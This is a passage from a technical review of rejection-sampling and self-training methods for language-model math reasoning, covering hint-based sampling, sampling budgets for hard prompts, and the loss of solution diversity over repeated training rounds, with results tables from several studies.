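They compared these with brute force, which resamples the same questions up to 64 or 128 times without help. Each cell below gives coverage of the training questions, then average accuracy on the test sets of AQuA, GSM8K and MATH, the three datasets used in training.

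| Training data | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions only | 21.0 | 37.3 | 50.0 | 28.3 |
| 8 samples | 52.6%; 21.5 | 68.6%; 36.9 | 79.8%; 52.2 | 61.9%; 25.2 |
| Brute force, up to 64 | 77.1%; 23.7 | 86.4%; 38.2 | 91.5%; 54.0 | 82.5%; 28.2 |
| Brute force, up to 128 | 80.7%; 23.8 | 88.7%; 37.6 | 92.2%; 52.4 | 85.1%; 28.3 |
| Final answer as hint | 99.0%; 23.4 | 98.5%; 38.7 | 99.5%; 53.8 | 98.3%; 28.1 |
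| Full solution as hint | 99.9%; 24.3 | 99.8%; 39.1 | 99.7%; 53.7 | 99.7%; 29.1 |
| Feedback from larger model | 96.3%; 25.0 | 97.3%; 39.3 | 96.9%; 55.7 | 96.4%; 29.0 |
| State reset | 82.0%; 25.9 | 90.2%; 41.6 | 93.6%; 55.0 | 86.7%; 31.2 |

With eight unguided samples, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B scored below their starting point. Every form of guidance beat eight unguided samples on all four models. Guidance also needed far fewer samples than unguided sampling at 128 samples. For Llama2-7B, state reset used 0.38 million samples in total, while the 128-sample version used 1.67 million. The advantage held when the models wrote programs to solve the problems. On CodeLlama-13B, state reset raised average accuracy from 27.9% to 33.0%.

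Coverage alone doesn't explain the accuracy ranking. State reset had the lowest coverage of the four guided methods on every model but the best accuracy on three of them. On Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, it covered barely more questions than brute-force sampling with 128 samples but scored two to three points higher. Going from 64 to 128 unguided samples raised coverage on all four models but lowered accuracy on two.

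One likely reason is that a correct final answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning when the model has seen the solution. Ding and colleagues found that models given the full solution tended to skip steps, which checking the final answer can't detect. State reset reveals only as much of the solution as the model needs, so the model does more of the reasoning itself. If this explanation is right, a prompt that enters the data through a hint revealing much of the solution raises measured coverage without teaching the model much about solving it unaided.

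### Whether progress on easy prompts reaches the hard ones

Over repeated rounds, chance differences in sampling reinforce themselves. Training on a prompt raises its acceptance rate, so it is more likely to enter the data again, while the acceptance rate of a prompt that was left out changes only through what the model learns from other prompts. In Ding and colleagues' set-up, each later round retrains the base model on the latest samples, so even the reference solution to a hard question is gone from the data after the first round.

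Training on other prompts can raise or lower a prompt's acceptance rate, and the direction matters a great deal. A prompt with a 1% acceptance rate and eight samples per round has a 28% chance of entering the data at least once in four rounds if its rate stays the same. The chance is 71% if the rate doubles each round until the prompt first enters, and 14% if it halves each round instead.

Optimists about accepted-only training expect something like the doubling, because hard problems share steps with easy ones. *RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this. The paper treats reasoning as a fixed number of steps, each dependent only on the previous one. It shows that if the model beats random guessing at every step, repeated rounds of training converge on the correct reasoning. With two steps and two options at each, a model that picks correctly 60% of the time at each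 step reaches 69%, 84% and 96% after one, two and three rounds. A model that picks correctly half the time at both steps never improves.

Chang and colleagues also ran their procedure on three small models, including GPT-2 and Phi-3-mini, and the measured curves followed the predicted ones. But the proof assumes far more samples than questions and an exact fit to the accepted data, which removes the two sources of loss that matter most here. The theorem therefore shows what the method can do when sampling is plentiful, but it doesn't establish what happens with eight samples per prompt.

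Experiments with accepted-only training have had mixed results on problems the model initially failed to solve. Havrilla and colleagues' expert iteration raised pass@96, so the model must have become able to solve some questions it had previously missed. In Chaudhry's experiment, training brought little improvement on hard problems. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 29.0% of the hard test problems when it took the most likely token at each step, and after one round of accepted-only training it solved between 23.3% and 29.7%, depending on the training set.

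GRPO did much better on the same hard test problems, raising accuracy to 40.7% when trained only on easy prompts and to 58.0% when trained on a mixture of difficulties. Training on easy prompts can therefore help with hard ones, but a single round of copying correct answers didn't achieve this. Chaudhry also ran three rounds of accepted-only training with fresh samples each time, which recovered about 30% of GRPO's overall advantage on the same prompts.

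He cautions that the experiment covers one synthetic task and one model, that the three-round gain is only slightly larger than the variation between machines, and that the accepted-only runs had no cap on examples per prompt, so easy problems dominated. The hard problems were also within the model's reach from the start, since the untrained model solved 98% of a 100-problem sample of the test set when given 64 tries.

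For harder problems, the available measurements come mostly from reinforcement learning, which also uses failed responses and constantly draws new samples, so they probably overestimate how much transfer accepted-only training could achieve. Zhu and Han followed their 147 unsolved problems through 1,200 steps of GRPO on the full set of 2,000. Pass@8 on the 147 rose from about 2% to about 24% within the first 300 to 400 steps and then levelled off. At the end, more than three-quarters of them still had no success in eight tries. Some of those may have low but useful success rates that eight tries would miss, but the plateau suggests that most of the transfer from easier problems had already happened.

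In other studies, reinforcement learning improved results on problems that the model had at first failed on every attempt. In *PRISM* (2026), IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite-3.3 started with a pass rate of zero on some code prompts, and its pass rate on them rose steadily during training. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal program specifications and tested it on 300 problems. Before reinforcement learning, the model found no correct solution to 43 of them in 256 tries. Afterwards it solved 33 of the 43 and failed only one problem that it had solved before. These were test problems, so the gains must come from transfer from the training problems.

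Transfer doesn't always raise a hard prompt's success rate enough for sampling to find a correct response. *POPE* (2026) reports that training on hard problems stalls when pass@k is near zero, even with larger batches or longer runs. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) gives an example with path-finding in graphs. Every reinforcement-learning method tested learned the task on small graphs, where the model began with a reasonable success rate, but none learned it on larger graphs, where the model began with no successes. Changing the mix of training data helped, but changing the algorithms' settings didn't.

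A less strict filter can also get training started. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model made no progress on programming tasks when only a program that passed every test earned a reward. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed led to some initial progress but soon stopped helping. When the reward again required passing every test, the model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before it began to solve the tasks reliably. A developer who judged the prompts by a few samples during those steps would probably have dropped them.

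A model can also lose the ability to solve problems it learned to solve earlier in training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model couldn't solve in 256 tries. Reinforcement learning made some of them solvable by the second pass over the training data, but by the twentieth pass the model could no longer solve some of these, or some others that the base model could solve from the start. On benchmarks of intermediate difficulty, such as OlympiadBench, later passes preserved or improved results with few tries per problem but worsened results with many.

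## Ways to obtain accepted outputs for hard prompts

To get more hard prompts into the training data, a developer can change how many samples the model draws for them, how much those samples vary, or what information the model is given. Drawing more samples keeps the accepted outputs closest to the model's usual writing but uses the most computation. Giving the model an answer or part of a solution takes far fewer samples, but the accepted outputs may depend on information the model won't have at test time.

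### More samples for hard prompts

Level-5 problems, the hardest, are the largest group in the MATH training set. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted how many of them remained in MetaMathQA, a synthetic dataset whose developers sampled solutions from GPT-3.5 and kept the correct ones. MetaMathQA had no new solution for 51.1% of the level-5 problems, and level-5 solutions made up only 10.5% of the total.

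Even a small model can solve most problems on a math benchmark if it gets enough tries. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a 7-billion-parameter math model, solved 90% of MATH500 (a 500-problem sample of the MATH test set) at least once in a little over 100 tries, and more than 99% with many more tries. A problem counted as solved if just the final answer was correct, so some of the rarest successes are probably lucky guesses.

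Tong and colleagues therefore set a target for accepted outputs instead of a fixed number of samples:

1. Sample several responses to each problem. The share that fail is the problem's difficulty score.
2. Set the number of correct responses to collect. The "Uniform" rule asks for 40 per problem. The "Prop2Diff" rule makes the number proportional to the difficulty score, with 192 for the hardest problems and at least one for the easiest.
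3. Keep sampling until the problem reaches its target or hits a cap on total samples.
4. Fine-tune on the collected responses together with the original human-written solutions.

Collecting k accepted outputs takes k/a(x) samples on average, so getting the same number for every prompt requires far more samples for hard prompts than for easy ones. The table below compares a prompt with an 80% acceptance rate and one with a 1% rate, with the Prop2Diff target set to 192 times the failure rate.

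| Acceptance rate | Uniform: target | Uniform: average samples | Prop2Diff: target | Prop2Diff: average samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 50 | 38 | 48 |
| 1% | 40 | 4,000 | 190 | 19,000 |

Under Uniform, the hard prompt needs 80 times as many samples as the easy one. In a dataset with equal numbers of both, almost 99% of the sampling would go to the hard prompts. Uniform does remove the 80-to-1 imbalance in training weight. Prop2Diff gives the hard prompt about five times as many examples as the easy one.

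The last few problems need by far the most samples. With a cap of 2,048 samples per problem, more than 90% of problems reached their Uniform target, for about 5 million samples in total. Prop2Diff needed a cap of at least 8,000 and more than 15 million samples to do the same. For their final datasets of roughly 590,000 examples each, Tong and colleagues kept sampling until more than 95% of problems reached their targets, which took about 150 million samples and 160 A100 GPU-days. They suggest that stopping at 85% or 90% might work nearly as well.

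They compared both rules with ordinary rejection sampling, using the same generator and the same amount of data:

| Model trained | MATH: ordinary | MATH: Uniform | MATH: Prop2Diff | GSM8K: ordinary | GSM8K: Uniform | GSM8K: Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 38.7% | 43.5% | 45.5% | 82.3% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 39.7% | 45.3% | 46.6% | 81.7% | 82.5% | 81.1% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 53.0% | 52.9% | 53.6% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 86.8% |
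| Llama3-70B | 53.1% | 54.9% | 56.1% | 90.3% | 90.4% | 89.6% |

Prop2Diff raised MATH scores by nearly seven points for the two weaker models, but it lowered scores on the easier GSM8K by about a point for all four models. Its average gain across six benchmarks was 4.5 points for each of the weaker models and only about one point for the stronger two. Tong and colleagues suspect that the stronger models had already learned most of what they could from these training problems, in which case new problems would help more than new solutions to old ones.

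A single accepted output doesn't seem to be enough for a hard problem. When Tong and colleagues added one correct response for every problem that ordinary rejection sampling had missed, accuracy on MATH barely changed. But guaranteeing one response for each easy problem in small Prop2Diff datasets raised GSM8K accuracy by about eight points. So a model may learn less about hard prompts than prompt coverage suggests.

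Tong and colleagues generated all their training data with DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, regardless of which model they were training. Their experiment therefore shows the value of balancing accepted outputs from a teacher model. A weaker model training on its own outputs would have a lower acceptance rate, so it would need more samples to get the same number of accepted outputs.

Continuing to sample only the prompts that have no accepted output yet takes fewer samples. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model tries every prompt twice, the unsolved ones ten more times, and those still unsolved a hundred more times. This gives each prompt the same chance of entering the data as 112 samples would. A prompt with a 1% acceptance rate has a 68% chance and takes 100 samples on average, while one with an 80% rate takes only 2.4.

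These graded budgets do little to increase the number of accepted outputs per hard prompt. The 1% prompt gets one accepted output on average, and the 80% prompt gets about two. A prompt with a 10% rate gets nearly four, because it often reaches the last stage and then yields many accepted outputs.

The measured gains were small. Liu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on its own self-correction dialogues, then trained it again with the graded-budget data added. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 75.4% to 76.0%, but accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, fell from 16.7% to 13.3%. When trained on the graded-budget data alone, the model scored 74.4% on MATH500, compared with 74.2% before any of this training. They reported no comparison between graded and equal budgets, so the effect of grading the budgets is unknown.

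### More varied samples

Extra samples are less useful if they repeat the same failed approach. A higher temperature makes samples more varied, but *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that it consistently made the trained models worse. When GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was sampled at higher temperatures, more of its correct answers followed from faulty reasoning, and the filter still accepted them.

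*From Noise to Diversity* (2026) varies the input instead. A language model converts each token of the prompt into a vector before processing it. The method appends to these a short run of random vectors, usually 10 to 20, with the same overall mean and variance as the model's real token vectors. It draws new ones for every sample. The developer then discards the random vectors and trains on the original prompt with the accepted response, so the fine-tuned model does not need them.

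The random vectors contain no information about the problem. They disturb the first few tokens of the response, which can send the reasoning down a different path, and then lose influence as the text grows. If there are L random vectors and n real tokens so far, the share of the model's attention that goes to the random ones is

$$w = \frac{L}{L + n\,e^{g}}$$

where g measures how much more strongly the model attends to an average real token than to an average random one. With g = 0 and L = 20, the share is 17% after 100 real tokens and 2% after 1,000. In the paper's measurements g also tended to rise during generation, which makes the influence fade faster.

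Raising the temperature flattens the model's token probabilities without changing their order, whereas adding random vectors can change which token ranks first. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct kept an accuracy of 73.3% with random vectors at a temperature of 1, but its accuracy dropped to 20.8% without them at a temperature of 2. On AIME24, adding new random vectors to each sample raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 tries from 20.0% to 36.7%.

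To test the method as a way of collecting training data, the researchers took 32,737 maths problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had solved at most once in four tries. For each problem, they drew eight new samples with random vectors and eight without. Coverage was 23.75% without the vectors and 49.68% with them. They then fine-tuned the model on each set of correct solutions and tested it, without random vectors, on five benchmarks.

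| Training data | Problems covered | Correct samples | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 40.26% |
| Ordinary samples | 23.75% | 5.54% | 42.11% |
| Samples with random vectors | 49.68% | 17.45% | 43.77% |

Doubling the coverage added 1.66 points of test accuracy. Some of that gain may come from having more data, since these rates imply about 46,000 correct solutions with random vectors and 15,000 without. *From Noise to Diversity* acknowledges that the two datasets differ in size and composition.

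Greater variety alone doesn't explain why the success rate per sample tripled, because it would spread successes over more problems without improving the average sample. One possible reason is that the researchers chose these problems because the unmodified model failed on them. A sampler that produces somewhat different outputs would tend to do better on such a set even if it were no better overall.

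The method adds almost no computation per sample, but the developer must be able to feed vectors directly into the model. It left half of the hard problems without an accepted output, and it can help only if some disturbance gives the model a real chance of success.

### Showing the model the answer

Zelikman and colleagues' alternative to a higher temperature was to give the model the answer and ask for the reasoning, which they call rationalization. One round of STaR goes as follows:

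1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for every training question, and the developer keeps the correct ones.
2. For each question it got wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer marked in the prompt. The developer keeps the new reasoning if it ends in that answer.
3. The developer removes the marked answer from the prompt, as though the model had found the reasoning unaided.
4. The original model trains on both sets, and the result generates the data for the next round.

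Giving the model hints requires one additional sample per failed question. Hints raised GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit addition from under 1% to 32% after one round. The model also learned several lengths of sum at once, whereas without hints it had to master each length before making progress on the next. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, hints raised the share of training questions used from 69.7% to 86.7% and accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%.

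On GSM8K, hints raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%. They added just 0.5% of the training questions, so GPT-J usually couldn't write a solution that reached the answer even when given it. Zelikman and colleagues also couldn't get the method started with the still smaller GPT-2, even on addition. Questions with few possible answers, such as yes-or-no questions, cause the opposite problem, because much poor reasoning reaches the right answer by chance.

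#### Why hinted reasoning can mislead

In principle, knowing the answer should do no harm. The accepted distribution, p⁺, is the distribution of the model's unaided reasoning, restricted to cases that reach the correct answer. Sampling directly from p⁺ would produce accepted outputs for hard prompts without generating any rejected ones.

Putting the answer in the prompt changes the distribution the model samples from, so it may write reasoning that it would almost never write from the question alone. Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the prompt gives the answer as 408. The model might write that the product is around 400 and must end in 8, so it is 408. The filter accepts this, but 398 and 418 fit the argument equally well, and a model that learned to reason this way couldn't multiply two new numbers.

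Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured the harm from training on solutions written with the answer already given. They had Qwen3-8B write solutions to the same 935 maths problems twice, once from the question alone and once with the answer in the prompt and a request for reasoning that arrives at it. Both sets of solutions passed the same answer check. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each set.

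| Test set | Trained on unhinted solutions | Trained on hinted solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| AIME 2024–2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% |

The untrained model scored 95.2% on MATH-500, so training on unhinted solutions did not reduce accuracy, while training on hinted ones lowered it by about 16 points. Hinted solutions were shorter, but shortening the unhinted ones to match made no difference. The drop seemed more closely related to how early the answer first appeared, which was in the first fifth of the reasoning in 47% of hinted solutions and 27% of unhinted ones. After training on hinted solutions, the model also tended to state answers early on questions where it had no hint. Training only on the hinted solutions that gave the answer early reduced MATH-500 accuracy to 64.2%. When the line that first stated the answer was deleted from those solutions,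 accuracy rose to 88.8%.

Most of the loss came from asking the model to argue towards the answer. When the prompt still showed the answer but told the model to derive the result first, the loss fell from 16.2 points to 4.3, and with more neutral instructions it was about one point. A developer who needs hints can therefore avoid much of the loss by changing the prompt's wording.

The model could solve all 935 problems without a hint, so this comparison doesn't measure the main benefit of hints, which is coverage. Lee and colleagues tested coverage separately by using hints only for problems the model had failed, as STaR does. The result was still 4.0 points worse than leaving those problems out.

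The models and tasks were very different from STaR's, which may explain the apparent contradiction. STaR's GPT-J had little reasoning ability to lose, whereas Qwen3-8B already wrote long, effective solutions and learned a worse habit from hinted data. Across eight models, the loss ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had room to improve, rose from 79.6% to 82.4% when trained on hinted solutions and to 89.7% when trained on unhinted ones. Lee and colleagues found no loss on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, which is consistent with STaR's largest benchmark gain being on CommonsenseQA.

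Some newer methods train a model to match the token probabilities it produces when it can see the answer or other feedback. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) re-examined two of these methods in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, using Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and OLMo-3-7B. They found that the reported gains did not consistently carry over to unseen problems, and they attribute most of the gains to overfitting or to the transfer of reasoning the model could already do.

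### Starting from part of a solution

Ding and colleagues' state reset starts the model from part of a solution during accepted-only training. *POPE*, whose name stands for privileged on-policy exploration, applies the same idea to reinforcement learning on much harder problems:

1. Collect problems that the model fails in all of 128 tries, and obtain a human-written solution to each.
2. Have the model continue from openings of several lengths, and keep the shortest one from which it succeeds at least once. If none works, use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
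3. Train on equal numbers of plain problems and guided ones. A guided prompt contains the opening and an instruction to build on it.
4. Reward the model for reaching the correct answer. It trains on its own continuation and never learns to reproduce the human text.

The researchers used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 256 hard problems. In the results below, the model answers without guidance. The first two columns of figures cover the hard training problems, and the last covers AIME 2025, a separate competition test.

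| Training | Hard problems: pass@1 | Hard problems: pass@16 | AIME 2025: pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| Hard and guided | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% |
| Hard, with 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% |
| Hard and guided, with 256 easy | 14.3% | 38.9% | 58.8% |
| Hard, with 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% |
| Hard and guided, with 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% |

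Guidance mostly helped the model solve more of the problems at least once. Its effect on pass@1 was small when the training set contained only hard problems. The untrained model had failed 128 times on each of these problems, but it solved a few of them on new samples. Some acceptance rates were therefore low rather than zero, which gave ordinary reinforcement learning some correct outputs to learn from.

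Skills that the model learns with guidance have to carry over to the unguided problem. *POPE* suggests that this happens because the model restates and revisits the opening while reasoning, so it practises steps close to those it would need if it started alone. To test this, the researchers told the model to continue without repeating or paraphrasing the opening. It then did better on guided problems and worse on unguided ones, which supports the explanation. If the opening is too long, the model may learn only to finish a nearly complete solution.

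#### Whether easy problems get in the way

Adding easy problems improved AIME scores but reduced pass@1 on the hard set from 13.6% to 8.2%, and then to 2.2%. *POPE* attributes this to "ray interference", in which training keeps improving performance on problems that already earn rewards, and the resulting changes to the shared weights make the other problems harder to learn. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, describes a run in which the share of problems unsolved in 16 tries fell and then rose. After about 150 steps, the model could no longer solve some problems it had solved before training.

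Easy problems also take up part of the training mix, so the model may have practised less on the hard ones. An experiment with two problems suggests that less practice isn't the whole explanation. Adding an unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one, while adding a closely related easy problem, solved about as often at the start, slightly sped it up. In Chaudhry's counting task, where all the problems were of one kind and the model could already sometimes solve the hard ones, training on easy prompts improved results on hard ones. Dropping easy problems altogether as a precaution would give up the large gains they brought on AIME.

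*POPE* also tested a method closer to accepted-only training, fine-tuning the model on the human opening followed by a correct continuation that the model had written. Pass@1 on the hard problems was 5.1%, well below the 13.6% from reinforcement learning without guidance, and the AIME score fell from 48.1% to 38.1%. The fine-tuning included the human-written text as well as the model's own, so these results don't show how well the accepted continuations would have worked alone. Ding and colleagues' better results with state reset, on older models and easier problems, suggest that partial solutions can still be useful without reinforcement learning.

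### When no sample is ever accepted

If a prompt's acceptance rate is zero, larger or graded sampling budgets produce no accepted outputs. Random vectors help only if they lead the model to a correct solution that it already has the knowledge to complete. If the model lacks that knowledge, the information has to come from outside it.

Every method here filters outputs with an answer key, which is itself outside information. Rationalization also shows the model the answer while it writes a solution, but a final answer gives little information about how to reach it. Partial solutions supply some of the missing steps, as does feedback from a stronger model, which Ding and colleagues tried. Sampling from a stronger model supplies whole solutions. DART-Math does this for Mistral-7B, and Liu and colleagues found it far more effective than their own method. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 84.2% on MATH500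 after training on solutions from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, compared with 76.0% after training on its own data.

Outside solutions can also be hard to learn from. *POPE* reports that after Qwen3-4B-Instruct was fine-tuned on complete human solutions to the hard problems, it solved only 2.0% of those same problems per try, and its AIME 2025 score fell from 48.1% to 33.9%. The paper suggests that problems requiring knowledge the model lacks may still need training targets derived from such solutions, but it leaves open how to construct them without the model merely memorizing the text.

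## How the range of solutions shrinks over repeated rounds

A model can lose correct solutions to a prompt even if it produces accepted outputs for that prompt in every round. The developer trains on a finite sample of the model's outputs, and a correct solution that is missing from the sample by chance usually becomes less likely in the next round. Exact filtering avoids this loss only because it assumes unlimited samples.

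### Sampling drift

The effect is easiest to calculate for a single prompt with several correct solutions. Suppose the developer keeps K accepted outputs and the fine-tuned model reproduces them exactly, writing each with probability 1/K. Let D be the chance that two accepted samples from the earlier model are different solutions. Drawing two samples from the fine-tuned model amounts to picking two of the K outputs at random, with the same one allowed twice. With probability 1/K, both picks land on the same output and the samples match. Otherwise they are two separate draws from the earlier model, which differ with probability D. On average, then,

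$$\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{new}}]=\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)D$$

The fine-tuned model produces only accepted outputs, so if the developer draws K samples again, the same factor applies in the next round. The table gives the average share of D that remains.

| Accepted outputs per round | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 42% | 6% |
| 16 | 94% | 82% | 52% |
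| 100 | 99% | 97% | 90% |

The table is an illustration and doesn't predict how much any real model would lose. Real models don't fit their data so closely. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, credits Seddik and colleagues (2024) with deriving the effect and its rate for simple models repeatedly refitted to their own samples.

The drift favors no solution. Each solution's expected share stays the same from round to round, but its actual share changes at random until only one solution remains. A solution that starts at 10% has a 10% chance of being the one that remains. It is much more likely to disappear early, because four samples miss it 66% of the time, and a model that fits its data exactly then never produces it again. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) describes the same order of events in research on "model collapse", the decline of models retrained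 on their own text. Rare outputs vanish first, and the model then converges on a single kind of output.

Hard prompts are most at risk of losing their range of solutions because they have the fewest accepted outputs. If only one sample passes, the model keeps a single solution after one round. The prompt can still count towards prompt coverage even though the model has lost the other solutions.

### What slows the drift and what speeds it up

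Removing duplicates slows the loss of variety. Suppose a model produces one solution to a prompt 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, so that two samples differ 18% of the time. With four samples per round and duplicates kept, that figure falls to about 8% on average after three rounds. If the developer keeps only one copy of each distinct solution, the two get equal weight whenever both appear, and the figure falls to about 13% instead. Removing duplicates can't restore a solution that none of the samples contained.

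Pooling the data from all rounds helps more. In the nth round, the developer adds K new outputs to the (n − 1)K already collected and trains on the whole pool. The factor for that round is 1 − 1/(Kn²), which quickly approaches 1. With K = 4, three rounds leave 68% of the original D instead of 42%, and the average never falls below 64%. Robert and Qader cite a related result by Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), who found that collapse depends on synthetic data replacing real data, and that accumulating both keeps the error bounded.

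Restarting from the base model has no effect in the idealized calculation, since a model that fits its data exactly learns the same distribution wherever it starts. Real fine-tuning falls well short of an exact fit, so a restarted model keeps some of the probability the base model gave to solutions missing from the data, while a model trained continuously carries over the narrowing from every earlier round. Havrilla and colleagues found restarting crucial for the best performance.

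Restarting from the base weights each round doesn't entirely prevent the loss of variety. In *Break Step* (2026), base models of 1 to 4 billion parameters continued 4,200 short openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, and a quality filter kept 2,100 of the continuations. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base weights on these and repeated the process, so only text passed from one generation to the next. The models' vocabulary still became less varied, much faster in some models than in others. StableLM-2-1.6B was among the fastest to lose variety, and SmolLM2-1.7B was the slowest.

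That experiment reused the same random seed in every generation, which can cause narrowing by itself. Srivastava describes work by Liu and Han (2026), who traced a rapid loss of vocabulary to random draws that the sampling software shared across requests and replayed in each generation. The rapid loss disappeared when they changed the seeds. A developer who runs several rounds should also change the seeds, and suspect a software fault if the outputs narrow unusually fast.

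Sampling at a temperature below 1 narrows the range of solutions, and drawing more samples doesn't reduce this effect. The low temperature makes likely tokens more likely, and a model that trains on the results learns the sharpened probabilities. Suppose that at one point in a solution the model chooses between two equally good next tokens with probabilities of 75% and 25%. If the developer samples at a temperature of 0.75 and the model fits the data exactly, the first token's share rises to 81%, 88% and 93% over three rounds. Samplers that cut off the least likely tokens narrow the range further by removing some continuations entirely.

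### Measurements over several rounds

Havrilla and colleagues tracked two measures of solution diversity over rounds of expert iteration. "Exact" diversity counts two solutions as different if their text differs at all, while "trace" diversity compares only the sequence of calculations. The pre-trained Llama-2 models in this part of the study had no human solutions to train on and began with two worked examples in the prompt.

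Both measures rose for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models during the first two rounds, when accuracy also improved most. On GSM8K, the prompted models answered at most 5% of questions correctly when they took the most likely token at each step, so they started with few correct solutions. As they improved, they could write more correct solutions, and more distinct ones.

After the second round, trace diversity levelled off and in some cases fell slightly, while accuracy still rose slowly. The 13-billion-parameter model's exact diversity kept rising, and after four rounds almost every sample was unique text, but the model was rewording the same calculations. Havrilla and colleagues interpret the later rounds as the start of overfitting to single-try accuracy.

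In the experiments that began with human solutions, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@96 rose from 72% to 80% with expert iteration, but shorter training on the human solutions alone achieved about half of that gain. The 72% comes from a model trained on those solutions for four passes. After only two passes, the model scored 76% and produced an average of 3.7 distinct correct solutions per training question in 96 samples, compared with 2.9 after four passes.

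In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) found a steadier decline in the range of solutions. They first fine-tuned each model on reference solutions, then repeatedly sampled 50 answers per question, kept the correct ones and trained the latest model on them. Accuracy generally rose for four or five rounds, then levelled off or slipped. In its best round, Mistral-7B reached 68.9% on GSM8K, up from 61.8%, and 15.4% on MATH, up from 11.6%.

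To measure diversity, they drew 50 outputs per problem from Mistral-7B after each round and computed three scores:

- the number of distinct word sequences, from one to five words long
- the average difference in meaning between outputs, according to a separate model that converts sentences to vectors
- for maths, the share of equations that were distinct

All three measures fell as accuracy rose. They fell for incorrect answers as well as correct ones, even though the training data contained no incorrect answers. Filtering can't directly explain the drop for incorrect answers. This drop suggests that fine-tuning made the model's writing more uniform in general.

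The two studies differ in several ways that would affect diversity.

| | Havrilla and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Pre-trained model with two examples | Model fine-tuned on reference solutions |
| Samples per question | 96 | 50 |
| Sampling temperature | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Training data | Distinct correct solutions from all rounds | Correct solutions from the latest round |
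| Weights at the start of each round | Pre-trained model | Previous round's model |

Every row gives a reason to expect more narrowing in Wu and colleagues' experiment, so the comparison can't show which difference matters most. Havrilla and colleagues did test one of these differences, the number of samples. With 4 per question instead of 96, their models needed more rounds but ended only a few percentage points less accurate. The simple drift calculation predicts severe narrowing with four samples per round, so either pooling and restarting prevented much of it or the models were learning solutions from other questions.

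Wu and colleagues also tested whether the later models had learned to solve harder problems. They collected the test problems that a later model got right and the first fine-tuned model got wrong when each gave its single most likely answer, then let the first model try them up to 64 times. It solved nearly all of them. Most of the improvement therefore came from more reliably choosing correct answers that the first model could already write.

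When Wu and colleagues trained on GSM8K and tested on the algebra problems in MATH, accuracy fell over the rounds, and the accuracy gap between the easiest and hardest problems grew as a fraction of accuracy on the easiest. They suggest that the loss of diversity may be responsible, but they didn't separate its effect from other effects of long training on one dataset, such as learning the style of GSM8K questions.

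#### When measures of diversity disagree

A model's range can appear to grow by one measure and shrink by another. Srivastava trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on its own unfiltered text for nine generations. At a sampling temperature of 1, a 13,000-word sample from the last model had 24% fewer distinct words than one from the first. But the chance that two randomly chosen words matched had fallen by almost half, because the most common words made up a smaller share of the text. The drift calculation would predict more matches, so it evidently doesn't apply to the word counts of a neural network trained on whole passages.

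At a training temperature of 0.70, all of Srivastava's measures showed a loss of diversity, and at 1.25 they all showed a gain. Between about 0.93 and 1.04, some measures showed a loss and others a gain. Fine-tuning on human text could produce the same disagreement while the model's predictions improved, so neither a loss nor a gain on these measures is a reliable warning of damage.

For tasks with checkable answers, pass@k is more informative than word counts because it measures whether at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Counts of distinct equations or calculation traces are the next best measure, since they at least ignore rewording. A developer who tracked only the number of unique responses would have concluded that Havrilla and colleagues' larger model was still diversifying in its last rounds.

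### Self-distillation

Self-distillation trains a model to match its own better-informed token probabilities, and the extra information can be an accepted output. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, studied a method of this kind:

1. The model answers a question several times, and a checker identifies the correct responses.
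2. A second copy of the model, whose weights are a running average of the first copy's, reads one of the correct responses as a demonstration.
3. The second copy calculates its own probabilities for each token of every response the first copy wrote.
4. The first copy trains to match those probabilities.

Common solutions gain twice. They are more likely to be chosen as demonstrations, and the teacher gives higher probability to responses that resemble the demonstration. Suppose one correct response starts out k times as likely as another. The paper derives the ratio between them under the method's optimal policy as

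$$k\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{1+\beta}\right)$$

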